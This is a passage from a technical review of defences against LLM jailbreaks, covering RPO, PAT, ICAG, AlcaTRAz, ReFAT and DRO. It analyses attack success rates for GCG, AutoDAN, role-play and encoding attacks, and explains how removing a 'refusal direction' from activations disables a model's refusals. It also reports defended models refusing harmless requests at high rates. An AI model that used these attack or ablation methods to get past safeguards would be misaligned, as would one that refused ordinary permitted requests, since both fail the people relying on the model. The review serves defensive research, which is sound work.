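A trained attacker model could make the search much faster. AdvPrompter, a language model built by Paulus and colleagues, takes a harmful request and writes a suffix for it. Training alternates between searching for natural-sounding suffixes that make the target model likely to agree and fine-tuning the attacker model to produce suffixes like them. Once trained, AdvPrompter writes an attack in one to two seconds. GCG and another gradient-based method took 20 to 23 minutes for an attack on a single request, and around six hours for a suffix shared across requests.

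With such a model, RPO could generate 250 attacks in about eight minutes, or about two seconds each. But the attacker model learned to beat the target as it was during training. When the defensive prompt changes, the attacker needs further training, which takes much longer than two seconds.

### A weak search makes a defence look strong

A prompt can only learn to resist the attacks that the inner loop finds. Let $\hat{\mathcal{A}}(d)$ be the attacks that the search finds against prompt $d$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all possible attacks. With $S(d,a)$ again standing for the success rate of attack $a$ against that prompt,

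$$\max_{a \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}(d)} S(d,a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} S(d,a)$$

The developer sees only the left side. If it falls during training, the prompt may have improved, or the search may have become worse at finding attacks that still work. In the second case training also stalls, because the model already refuses every attack the search returns, so the refusal loss is close to zero and the outer loop has almost nothing to correct.

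Attacks succeed much more often when they get several attempts. AdvPrompter's suffixes vary between attempts, and Paulus and colleagues found that, on requests it had not trained on, it jailbroke undefended Vicuna-7B 33.4% of the time with one attempt and 87.5% of the time with ten. If every request were equally hard, ten independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The actual figure is lower because some requests are much harder to get answered than others, and an inner loop with a small budget will tend to miss attacks on the harder ones.

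Paulus and colleagues also showed this false confidence directly in an experiment, though they adversarially trained the model's weights instead of a defensive prompt. They generated 2,000 attacks with AdvPrompter and fine-tuned the target model to refuse them. On held-out requests, with one attempt per request, the same attacker's success rate fell from 43.3% to 0.9% on Vicuna-7B and from 58.7% to 0.0% on Mistral-7B. They then trained the attacker further against the hardened models, and its success rate recovered to roughly a third of the original, which would be around 14% on Vicuna and 20% on Mistral.

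So fine-tuning made the models more robust, but much less than the test with the frozen attacker suggested. The experiment stops after one round of defence, and Paulus and colleagues propose alternating between the two models as future work. Their results therefore show that a fresh search measures robustness more accurately, but not that training on the attacks it finds gives a better defence.

ICAG got its strongest results on GPT-3.5, the model on which its attack agent performed worst. Zhou, Han and colleagues had the agent rewrite human-written templates and tried the results on undefended models. Rewriting raised the templates' success rate from 73.33% to 91.73% on Mistral-7B and from 55.20% to 87.73% on Vicuna-7B. On GPT-3.5 it lowered the rate from 12.27% to 8.53%, which the researchers attribute to the agent having few successful attacks to learn from. The rewritten attacks never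 succeeded against any of the ICAG prompts for GPT-3.5, but this is weak evidence that the prompts work, since the original templates would have been a harder test.

A test attack that resembles the training attack can hide the same problem. When Mo and colleagues tested PAT against GCG, they gave the test attack the same string length, number of epochs, shortlist size and number of candidates as the training attack. The resulting ASR of 0% to 1% may not hold against a longer search. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this is a general fault in the field, because researchers test most defences on fixed attack strings or on optimisers with too little compute.

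### Did ten rounds of new attacks improve ICAG?

ICAG comes closest to directly testing whether regenerating attacks improves defensive prompts. Zhou, Han and colleagues saved the system prompt at several points in training. ICAG-0 is the prompt that the defender writes from the original 80 templates, before the attack agent has acted. ICAG-10 is the prompt after ten rounds of new attacks.

Zhou, Han and colleagues tested each prompt against ten attacks. Five were methods such as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN applied to AdvBench requests. The other five applied 75 further human-written templates to five harmful requests, with the templates used alone or combined with another method. GPT-4o judged the answers. They describe all ten attacks as unseen, but AutoDAN is part of ICAG's training loop, and the test templates come from the same collections as the training templates.

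The table gives the average ASR over the ten attacks, and the share of 200 harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| | No defence | ICAG-0 | ICAG-1 | ICAG-5 | ICAG-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ASR | 40.68% | 0.86% | 0.83% | 0.73% | 0.48% |
| GPT-3.5, harmless requests refused | 32.5% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ASR | 75.55% | 57.32% | 57.31% | 55.96% | 58.45% |
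| Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | 36.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna-7B, ASR | 64.48% | 55.67% | 51.74% | 51.81% | 50.64% |
| Vicuna-7B, harmless requests refused | 37.0% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASR | 1.54% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused | 30.5% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

On GPT-3.5, ICAG-0 already achieved about 99% of the reduction in ASR. On Mistral, the prompt was slightly worse after ten rounds than after none, and on Llama-3 there was almost nothing left to improve. Only Vicuna improved noticeably, with ASR falling from 55.67% to 50.64%, mostly in the first round.

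AutoDAN accounts for a large part of the gain on Vicuna. Its success rate fell from 42.5% with ICAG-0 to 20.58% with ICAG-10, while the average over the other nine attacks fell by only about 3 points. AutoDAN's rate also varied a lot between rounds. It was 26.54% after one round, 35.58% after five and 20.58% after ten. With swings that large, a 5-point change in the average over all ten attacks could easily be partly luck.

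Zhou, Han and colleagues repeated the template-based tests with five different harmful requests and found the same pattern. Between ICAG-0 and ICAG-10, average ASR rose from 75.09% to 77.33% on Mistral and fell from 74.03% to 71.84% on Vicuna.

The repeat also shows how unreliable a test with five requests can be. Combination 2, a test attack that stacks several simple jailbreaking tricks, succeeded against GPT-3.5 with Self-Reminder 82.67% of the time on the first five requests and 12.00% on the second five. Without a defence, the rates were 85.33% and 82.13%, so the second set was not simply easier for the model to refuse.

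Even the gain on Vicuna cannot be confidently credited to the new attacks, because the defender in ICAG-10 also had ten more rounds than in ICAG-0 to edit its rules. A proper control would give the defender the same ten rounds on the original 80 templates, with the attack agent switched off. If the resulting prompt did as well as ICAG-10, the attack agent would not have contributed to the gain.

Training on new attacks can also weaken a defence against old ones. On a validation set built from the original templates, Vicuna's ASR rose slightly after the third round. Zhou, Han and colleagues attribute this to the defender's focus by then on new attacks rather than those it had already learned to stop. ICAG gives the defender only attacks that currently work, so a template it has learned to block is left out of later rounds unless that template starts working again. Keeping old attacks in the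 training set would be a simple remedy.

Refusals of harmless requests give a somewhat better case for running more rounds. They fell between ICAG-0 and ICAG-10 on all four models, most on GPT-3.5. But the attacks probably had little to do with this, since the defender also learns from wrongly refused requests. After ten rounds, GPT-3.5 still refused 55.0% of harmless requests, compared with 32.5% without a defence and 37.0% with Self-Reminder. MMLU scores hardly changed, so they did not reflect these extra refusals.

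As a defence, ICAG beat the hand-written prompts on average. Self-Reminder left GPT-3.5 with an ASR of 23.09%, and Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, left it with 19.36%. The margin was small on Vicuna, where Self-Reminder averaged 55.16%, slightly better than ICAG-0, and AutoDAN succeeded against it 9.81% of the time, about half its rate against ICAG-10.

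### Prompts moved between models

If attacks tailored to a model were important, a prompt trained on that model should protect it better than one trained on another model. Zhou, Han and colleagues tested this by moving the ICAG-5 prompts between their four models. On average, ASR was only 2.86 points higher with another model's prompt than with the model's own.

| ASR when the prompt protects | Trained on GPT-3.5 | Trained on Mistral | Trained on Llama-3 | Trained on Vicuna |
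|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73% | 6.75% | 1.23% | 12.12% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.89% | 55.94% | 60.62% | 58.94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.13% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52.14% | 55.16% | 52.04% | 51.81% |

The prompt trained on Llama-3 is the most informative because the inner loop must have found very few successful attacks on that model. None of the 375 plain template attacks in the main test succeeded against undefended Llama-3. Yet its prompt protected Vicuna almost exactly as well as the prompt trained on Vicuna, a model that is easy to attack, and it protected GPT-3.5 much better than the Vicuna prompt did. Only Mistral clearly benefited from a prompt trained on it.

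Zhou, Han and colleagues suggest a reason for this when discussing the weaker results on Mistral and Vicuna: strong attacks lead the defender to write more complicated rules, which such models struggle to follow. If so, a stronger inner loop can make a written defensive prompt worse.

The average also hides one serious failure. When GPT-3.5 used the prompt trained on Vicuna, the Combination 2 attack succeeded on 83.46% of AdvBench requests, compared with 1.73% when it used its own prompt. A developer who uses a prompt trained on another model could therefore see good results on nine attacks and still have little protection against the tenth.

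### What the ablations say about the attacker

Zhou, Han and colleagues tried five variants of ICAG, each trained for five rounds. Three change how the defender writes its rules, one changes the attacker model, and one changes the defender's assistant model. No variant removes the attack agent while keeping the rounds of defence.

| Average ASR | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
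| ICAG-5 | 0.73% | 55.96% | 51.81% |
| No milder version of the attack for comparison | 0.46% | 60.40% | 54.70% |
| Self-Reminder's template for writing the defence | 20.21% | 64.26% | 58.60% |
| Plain summary instead of a rule list | 0.83% | 61.98% | 51.07% |
| Llama-3-8B as the attacker | 2.75% | 56.78% | 57.11% |
| Llama-3-8B as the defender's assistant | 2.11% | 63.67% | 56.49% |

The instructions for writing the defence had by far the largest effect on GPT-3.5. Replacing them with Self-Reminder's template raised the average ASR from 0.73% to 20.21%, almost entirely because the new prompt failed against Combination 2. Ten rounds of regenerated attacks changed that average by less than half a percentage point.

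Only the variant with Llama-3-8B as the attacker tests the quality of the inner search. Zhou, Han and colleagues consider Llama-3-8B a weaker reasoner than GPT-3.5, and using it gave a worse defence on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, which supports the view that the attacker matters. However, both results are also worse than those of ICAG-0, which has no attack agent (2.75% against 0.86% on GPT-3.5, and 57.11% against 55.67% on Vicuna). Five rounds with a weak attacker may therefore be worse than stopping at the original templates, although these differences are small enough that a repeat run could reverse them.

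### Evidence from trained attackers

RPO and PAT add little to the comparison because neither group trained a prompt on frozen attacks to see whether it would do worse. Zhou and colleagues' ablations of RPO cover adaptive attacks, harmless use and cost, and Mo and colleagues vary the length of PAT's prefix and the weight on harmless questions.

A more recent comparison concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes adversarial training of the small model Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. The researchers supplemented the usual training set of fixed attack templates with new attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for successful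 attacks.

The additional attacks lowered ASR on the kinds of attack used in training, but ASR on a held-out family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacks RL-Hammer generated were concentrated on just two templates, a failure known as mode collapse. Once it found a method that worked reliably, the reward did not encourage searching for another.

This experiment concerns prompt injection and weight-level training, and the 5-point increase on one family is modest, but the same thing could easily happen when training a defensive prompt. PAT's attacker has only one string at a time. RPO keeps only the strongest attack for each instruction, so if GCG usually produces the strongest one, the suffix will rarely train on anything else. ICAG has some protection because it starts from 80 different templates and tells the attacker model to preserve each one's main structure when rewriting it.

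Variety in the starting set may also be why ICAG-0 does so well. Zhou, Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality and diversity of the initial templates, and the results suggest that these matter more than the later rounds. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from collecting more varied attacks at the start than from regenerating similar ones ten times. The AdvPrompter experiment shows that the finished prompt still needs to be tested on fresh attacks.

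## How does the outer loop choose the defensive prompt?

Once the inner loop has produced its attacks, the outer loop searches for a prompt that makes the model refuse them. It can't test every possible prompt, because Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different 20-token suffixes. RPO and PAT instead start from one string and improve it one token at a time, ICAG has a language model write rules in English, and other methods evolve a population of candidates.

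### Gradient-guided token replacement

RPO and PAT search for a defence much as GCG searches for an attack. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to AutoPrompt, which compared replacements for only one position in the string at a time. GCG extended the comparison to all positions at once.

One update of the defensive prompt goes as follows:

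1. Compute the gradient of the defender's loss at each position in the prompt.
2. At each position, use the gradient to rank the whole vocabulary by how much each token should lower the loss, and keep the top 256.
3. Draw a random sample of replacements from these shortlists. Each one changes a single token.
4. Run the model with each sampled prompt and compute the actual loss over the training requests.
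5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss.

The ranking in step 2 relies on a linear estimate. If a position holds token $u$, and $E_u$ and $E_v$ are the vectors that the model uses for tokens $u$ and $v$, then replacing $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(v) - \mathcal{L}(u) \;\approx\; (E_v - E_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{E_u} \mathcal{L}$$

The gradient for one position gives an estimate of how every possible replacement there would change the loss, so the search can rank all 640,000 single-token changes to a 20-token suffix without trying any of them. But the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and one token's vector is usually far from another's. A replacement with a good estimate can easily make the prompt worse, so the search computes actual losses before choosing.

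| | RPO | PAT |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | 20 tokens, after the user's message | 15 tokens, before the user's message |
| Harmful training requests | 25 from AdvBench | 25 from AdvBench |
| Harmless training questions | None | 100 from MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries |
| Shortlist per position | 256 | 256 |
| Replacements tested per update | 64 | 512 |
| Length of training | 500 steps | 100 epochs |
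| Model used for training | Llama-2-7B | The protected model, or Vicuna-7B and 13B together for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

RPO tests about 1% of its 5,120 shortlisted replacements at each step, while PAT tests 13% of its 3,840. RPO partly makes up for this by taking more steps. With one replacement per update, RPO changes each position 25 times on average, compared with about 7 times for PAT.

The batch size probably also explains why Zhou and colleagues say an RPO suffix takes an eighth as much compute to optimize as a GCG suffix. Their GCG attack tests 512 replacements at each of 500 steps, exactly eight times as many as RPO. If that is how they got the figure, it leaves out the compute used to generate the training attacks.

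Neither algorithm compares the best new candidate with the current prompt. If all the sampled replacements make the prompt worse, the search still adopts the least bad one, and at the end it returns the latest prompt instead of the best one it found. Keeping a copy of the best prompt would be an easy improvement, but RPO's attacks change every 50 steps, so its saved prompts would have to be scored on the same set of attacks.

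PAT's pseudocode also builds the defender's shortlists from the refusal loss alone and uses the harmless questions only to score the sampled candidates. A token that would help with harmless questions but does little for refusal may therefore never reach a shortlist, though Mo and colleagues may have implemented this step differently.

To train one prefix on several models, PAT adds up their gradients and losses. The models must share a tokeniser, because the gradients for a given position can only be added if they refer to the same list of tokens. This limits how varied the training models can be. The prefix that Mo and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was trained on two sizes of Vicuna.

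### Searching without gradients

Gradient-guided replacement needs access to the model's weights and tends to produce gibberish. ICAG's written rules avoid both problems. Another option is evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores each one, and alters and combines the best to produce the next generation.

*Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the genetic algorithm behind the AutoDAN attack to evolve readable defensive suffixes. A language model first rewrites a hand-written suffix several times to create the starting population. The algorithm then replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between high-scoring candidates and has the language model revise some of them. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of two log-probabilities, one for refusing harmful requests and one for giving the usual answers to harmless ones. The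 method has no inner loop, and its 100 harmful training requests are plain AdvBench instructions.

The best suffix for Llama-2-7B, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," lowered the average success rate of six static attacks from 51.5% to 3.8%, compared with 16.8% for RPO's published suffix. The sentence is readable but doesn't mention safety, so it isn't obvious why it should make the model refuse. Almost any extra sentence might disrupt attacks prepared for the model without a suffix, and a test with random polite sentences would have helped to check this. The best suffix for Mistral-7B tells the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the question concerns "defective components", perhaps because repeated synonym replacement had garbled an earlier instruction.

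The outcome also depended heavily on the starting text. Xiong and colleagues measured helpfulness on Llama-2 by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. This rate was 81.37% without a defence, and 82.98%, 74.63% and 70.65% with suffixes evolved from three different starting texts. The paper's main result uses the first of these suffixes. RPO and PAT also improve a single string step by step, so they may be just as sensitive to the starting text, but neither paper reports repeated runs.

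*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) also uses evolution, but it evolves a rule for editing the user's message instead of a fixed prompt. The rule picks relative positions in the message, such as a third of the way through, and inserts punctuation before the word there, after it, or on both sides. In the paper's example, "How to make a bomb?" gains three exclamation marks at the front and some stray brackets, quotation marks and slashes further in. The idea is that jailbreaks depend on precise wording, so small changes stop them, while ordinary questions still work with some stray punctuation.

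AlcaTRAz evolves 50 candidate rules over 105 generations. Reš and colleagues built the training set from ten harmful requests about cybersecurity, each in its plain form and as rewritten by 22 attack methods, which gives 230 prompts. For every candidate, the target model answers all 230, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it complies. The candidate's fitness is the negative of the total score, minus a small penalty for added length. One run requires about 1.2 million answers and as many judgements.

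Scoring whole answers avoids the problems with opening phrases that affect RPO and PAT, and the method needs only the model's text output. But the judge gives an unrelated answer the same score as a refusal, so a rule that merely confuses the model also scores as safe. Reš and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, so the rule may have adapted to that judge's quirks.

Across 33 open models, AlcaTRAz lowered the average compliance score from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. Goal Prioritization lowered the average only to 5.98. The test requests were new, but the 22 attack methods were the same as in training, so the results don't show how well the rule works against a held-out attack family. AlcaTRAz was least effective against a random search for effective suffixes, which still had a median score of 8 after the edits.

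It is also unclear whether the evolution contributed anything. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the learned rule with random punctuation of the same length. They left out SmoothLLM, which makes random character edits, because they considered it too similar to AlcaTRAz, but that similarity would have made it a useful comparison.

AlcaTRAz also never updates its attacks. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) surveys methods that evolve both the attacks and the defence. One of these, DARWIN, keeps and refines the jailbreak strategies that still beat the current defence, and uses new strategies to train the next version of the defence.

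### Keeping the model useful

PAT uses its benign term to keep the search from choosing a prefix that makes the model refuse everything. In each epoch, the search computes this term on 25 of the 100 Bing questions.

The prefix's length, like the term's weight, $\alpha$, trades robustness against usefulness. When Mo and colleagues lengthened the prefix on Vicuna-7B, attack success fell close to zero, but a very long prefix lowered MMLU scores, which they attribute to the redundant text it adds to harmless conversations. Their list of training settings omits $\alpha$, so anyone reproducing PAT has to find a value.

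A value of $\alpha$ that works well for one dataset may not suit another, because the loss as written is summed over all the tokens of an answer. A long answer to a harmless question therefore counts for more than a one-line refusal, and switching to harmless questions with longer answers would shift the balance towards usefulness even with $\alpha$ unchanged. Averaging the loss over tokens would largely remove this effect.

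RPO trains on harmful requests only. The two papers report these scores on general tests:

| | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, defended | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO on Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 5.96 | 50% | 49% |
| RPO on Llama-2-7B | 6.18 | 6.05 | 46% | 46% |
| RPO on GPT-3.5 | 8.32 | 7.81 | 68% | 66% |
| RPO on GPT-4 | 9.32 | 9.20 | 85% | 85% |
| PAT on Vicuna-7B | 6.55 | 6.68 | 51.2% | 50.9% |
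| PAT on Llama-2-7B | 6.75 | 6.78 | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| PAT on GPT-3.5 | 8.39 | 8.06 | 64.6% | 60.8% |
| PAT on GPT-4 | 9.32 | 8.77 | 78.8% | 77.3% |

The benign term appears valuable in the Vicuna results but not in the GPT-4 results, where PAT lost 0.55 points on MT-Bench and RPO lost 0.12. This makes some sense, because the benign term protects the answers of the models used in training, which were the two Vicunas, and nothing in PAT's objective protects GPT-4's answers.

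The fairest comparison of RPO and PAT is on Llama-2-7B, where both groups trained and tested a prompt. RPO lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.13 and PAT raised it by 0.03. But the two papers' scores for the undefended model differ by 0.57, so differences in set-up affect the score much more than either defence does. Xiong and colleagues independently tested RPO's suffix for Llama-2. It lowered their measure of helpfulness from 81.37% to 79.23%, while Self-Reminder lowered it to 64.84%.

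Although the suffix is trained only to produce refusals, Zhou and colleagues report that it does not cause unnecessary ones. They suggest that it strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests instead of creating a new one. They also found that the model sometimes comments on the suffix in its answer, mostly when the user's message is short. They suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, but this would leave short jailbreaks undefended.

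Neither paper gives a benign pass rate, which Mia and colleagues measured for several defences in 2026. Obidov and colleagues found that fixed prompts perform worse on harmless requests that look harmful.

PAT's benign term has another gap, because harmful requests in training always come with an attack suffix and harmless questions never do. The prefix could therefore score well by making the model refuse anything that ends in gibberish, even if the request is harmless. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) identifies the same gap in testing. Over-refusal benchmarks use plain requests and attack benchmarks use harmful ones, so neither covers harmless content written in the form of an attack, such as an ordinary question in Base64.

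Evidence that defences learn such shortcuts comes from models fine-tuned against prompt injection. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single word common in attack data into a harmless input raised refusal rates by 40–50%. The models also tended to reject the second of two harmless tasks merely because it came second, in some cases up to 90% of the time. A 15-token prefix has much less capacity to learn shortcuts than a whole model, but "refuse if the ending is gibberish" is simple enough that the prefix might still learn it. Adding attack suffixes to some of PAT's harmless questions would discourage this with little extra effort.

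### Which attacks should count most?

The outer loop must also combine results from different attacks, and how it does so can determine which prompt it chooses. The invented example below shows attack success rates for three candidate prompts against three attack families.

| | Suffix | Role-play | Encoding | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2% | 60% | 30% | 30.7% | 60% |
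| Prompt B | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25.0% | 30% |
| Prompt C | 5% | 45% | 5% | 18.3% | 45% |

A developer who trains only against suffix attacks picks prompt A, which lets through 60% of role-play attacks. PAT runs this risk because its only training attack is a suffix. Minimizing the average attack success rate selects prompt C, while minimizing the worst-case rate selects prompt B.

AlcaTRAz selects by the average, since it adds up the scores for all 230 prompts, ten from each attack method. This makes sense if real attackers use the methods about equally often. If 80% of attacks were role-play and the other two families made up 10% each, the average would be 51.2% for A, 25.0% for B and 37.0% for C, so B would be the best choice. If attackers can find out which family works best, they will use it every time, and only the worst case matters.

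RPO uses a worst case too, but it picks the strongest attack separately for each request. To see why this matters, suppose an attacker tries all three families on every request and needs only one to work. If the families succeed independently of one another, the attacker gets through with probability

$$\text{B: } 1 - 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.70 = 58.0\%$$

$$\text{C: } 1 - 0.95 \times 0.55 \times 0.95 = 50.4\%$$

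Now C is better than B. The ranking would reverse if the families tended to succeed on the same requests. With complete overlap, the rates would be 30% for B and 45% for C. A table of success rates by family does not show this overlap, so a developer worried about persistent attackers also needs to record which requests each attack succeeded on.

RPO also uses losses instead of success rates, which again changes which prompt it chooses. The refusal loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusal, so it rises steeply as refusal becomes unlikely. Suppose one prompt makes the model refuse each of two attacks half the time, and another makes it refuse the first 95% of the time and the second 5%. Both prompts average 50% refusal, but the total loss is 1.39 for the first and 3.05 for the second. Even a plain sum of losses therefore favours a prompt that isn't very weak against any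 one attack.

A developer can do slightly better than B by choosing between prompts at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the system uses B with probability $q$ and C otherwise. The expected success rates, in percent, are

$$\text{suffix: } 20q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 15q$$

$$\text{role-play: } 25q + 45(1-q) = 45 - 20q$$

$$\text{encoding: } 30q + 5(1-q) = 5 + 25q$$

Using B more often helps against role-play and hurts against encodings. The worst case is lowest where the two are equal:

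$$45 - 20q = 5 + 25q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{40}{45} = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

At that point role-play and encodings each succeed about 27.2% of the time, and suffixes 18.3%. Using B alone would have given a worst case of 30%.

No other mixture of the three prompts does better. An attacker who uses role-play with probability 5/9 and encodings with probability 4/9 succeeds 27.2% of the time against either B or C, and 46.7% of the time against A. This attacker therefore succeeds at least 27.2% of the time against any mixture the developer chooses.

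The improvement of 2.8 points holds only if the attacker cannot see which prompt the system has drawn. An attacker who knows that C is in use will choose role-play and succeed 45% of the time. Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. If the system draws a new prompt for every message, someone who sends the same role-play attack ten times has a 69% chance of meeting C at least once. Drawing one prompt per user avoids this, but gives the user time to work out which prompt it is.

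Measurement error is another practical problem. With 100 test requests, a measured success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from mixing. A developer would need a much larger test to be confident that 8/9 is close to the best probability.

All of these choices also depend on which attack families are in the table, and it has no data on a fourth family such as persuasion. If persuasion succeeded 90% of the time against B and 20% of the time against A and C, B would have the highest worst-case attack success rate of the three, and the mixture of B and C would let through 82% of persuasion attacks.

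## Should training use one kind of attack or many?

A defensive prompt trained without persuasion attacks may do badly against them. Training on more kinds of attack could help, but each kind takes compute to generate, and some evidence suggests that training on one well-chosen kind protects about as well as training on several.

"One kind of attack" has two meanings in this research. Usually it means an attack pool drawn from a single family, as when PAT trains only on GCG-type suffixes. It can also mean an attack that edits the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it reads its input, along a single direction. Such an attack needs no jailbreak text. The main argument that one attack could replace many also comes from experiments with activations.

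### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's average activation on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the two is the refusal direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

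Here $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at a given layer. To test whether this direction matters, the researchers removed it from the activations at every layer and every token:

$$h' = h - \hat{v}\,\hat{v}^{\top} h, \qquad \hat{v} = v / \|v\|$$

Chat models that had refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's harmful requests then largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding $v$ made the models refuse harmless instructions.

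If every jailbreak worked by weakening this one component, a developer could train against its removal and skip the search for jailbreaks altogether.

### Training against the removal of refusal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested whether jailbreaks work this way. They collected successful GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written attacks on three models and measured how each attack shifted the activation at the last token of the user's message. For all four kinds of attack, the average shift was much more similar to the reverse of the refusal direction than chance would predict. When the researchers reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working.

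This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers kept only successful attacks, and a model that is about to comply should show a weak refusal signal at the last token whatever the attack did earlier. Adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset would probably stop an attack that had worked in some other way.

Still, the idea leads to a cheap form of weight-level adversarial training, called ReFAT. The model learns to refuse harmful requests while, in a share $\rho$ of cases, the training procedure deletes the refusal direction from its activations. In the notation used for PAT, where $y^{\text{no}}$ is a refusal and $r$ is a good answer to a harmless question $b$, the loss is

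$$-\rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^{\text{no}} \mid x, H - V)\big] \;-\; (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y^{\text{no}} \mid x, H)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(r \mid b)\big]$$

$H$ denotes the activations at all layers, and $H - V$ the same activations with the refusal direction removed. The model therefore has to learn to refuse without that direction. The direction changes with the weights, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and this recomputation replaces the inner loop.

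They compared ReFAT with models trained on other single kinds of attack. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues developed, trains on GCG suffixes that it keeps updating. CAT, from Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), uses continuous attacks, which shift the vectors that enter the model by gradient descent and need not correspond to any real text. These are the attack success rates on Mistral-7B, with the benign pass rate on XSTest in the last column:

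| Training attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Refusal direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| None, plain harmful requests only | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Continuous (CAT) | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
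| Refusal direction removed (ReFAT) | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

ReFAT used no jailbreak text in training, yet it resisted GCG better than R2D2 did and was clearly the best against PAIR. The results on Llama-3-8B were closer. ReFAT was again the best against PAIR, which succeeded 11.5% of the time, but GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT and 11.8% against CAT.

The saving in compute is very large. Per training step, R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes through the model and 6 backward passes, CAT needs 11 of each, and ReFAT needs 1.5 and 1. That makes ReFAT about 1,000 times cheaper than R2D2 by total passes. (Yu and colleagues give 1,700, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone.)

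Yu and colleagues also argue that the refusal direction is close to the worst possible change to the activations. But they compared it with only 99 random directions, and a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to affect refusal much. A direction found by gradient search would have been a stronger comparison.

Some of ReFAT's failures suggest that a single refusal direction doesn't cover every attack. Several GCG suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slangy English. The researchers had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones.

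### Tuning a prompt with no attacker

DRO (Directed Representation Optimization) applies the same geometry to a defensive prompt. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) first examined why hand-written safety prompts work. In eight chat models, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were already easy to tell apart without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups towards refusal without noticeably separating them further, which explains why such prompts cause needless refusals. With Meta's official safety prompt, Llama-2 refused 21% of the researchers' harmless questions, up from 4%.

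DRO tries to move the two groups in opposite directions:

1. GPT-3.5 writes 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as capturing a person and capturing precious moments on camera. The questions have similar lengths, so harm is the main difference between the groups.
2. The model answers each question 20 times, both without a safety prompt and with each of three hand-written ones. This gives a refusal rate for every combination.
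3. A standard compression method (principal component analysis) reduces the last token's activation at the top layer to four numbers. A logistic regression then predicts the refusal rate from these numbers, and its weights give the refusal direction. This is a different estimate from the difference in averages that Arditi and colleagues use.
4. Gradient descent adjusts a defensive prompt made of learned vectors, starting from the text of a hand-written prompt.

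Let $f(d,x)$ be the regression's refusal score for request $x$ with prompt $d$, $d_0$ the original hand-written prompt, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The main loss is

$$\begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(f(d,x) - f(d_0,x)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful} \\ -\log\big[1 - \sigma\big(f(d,x) - f(d_0,x)\big)\big] & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless} \end{cases}$$

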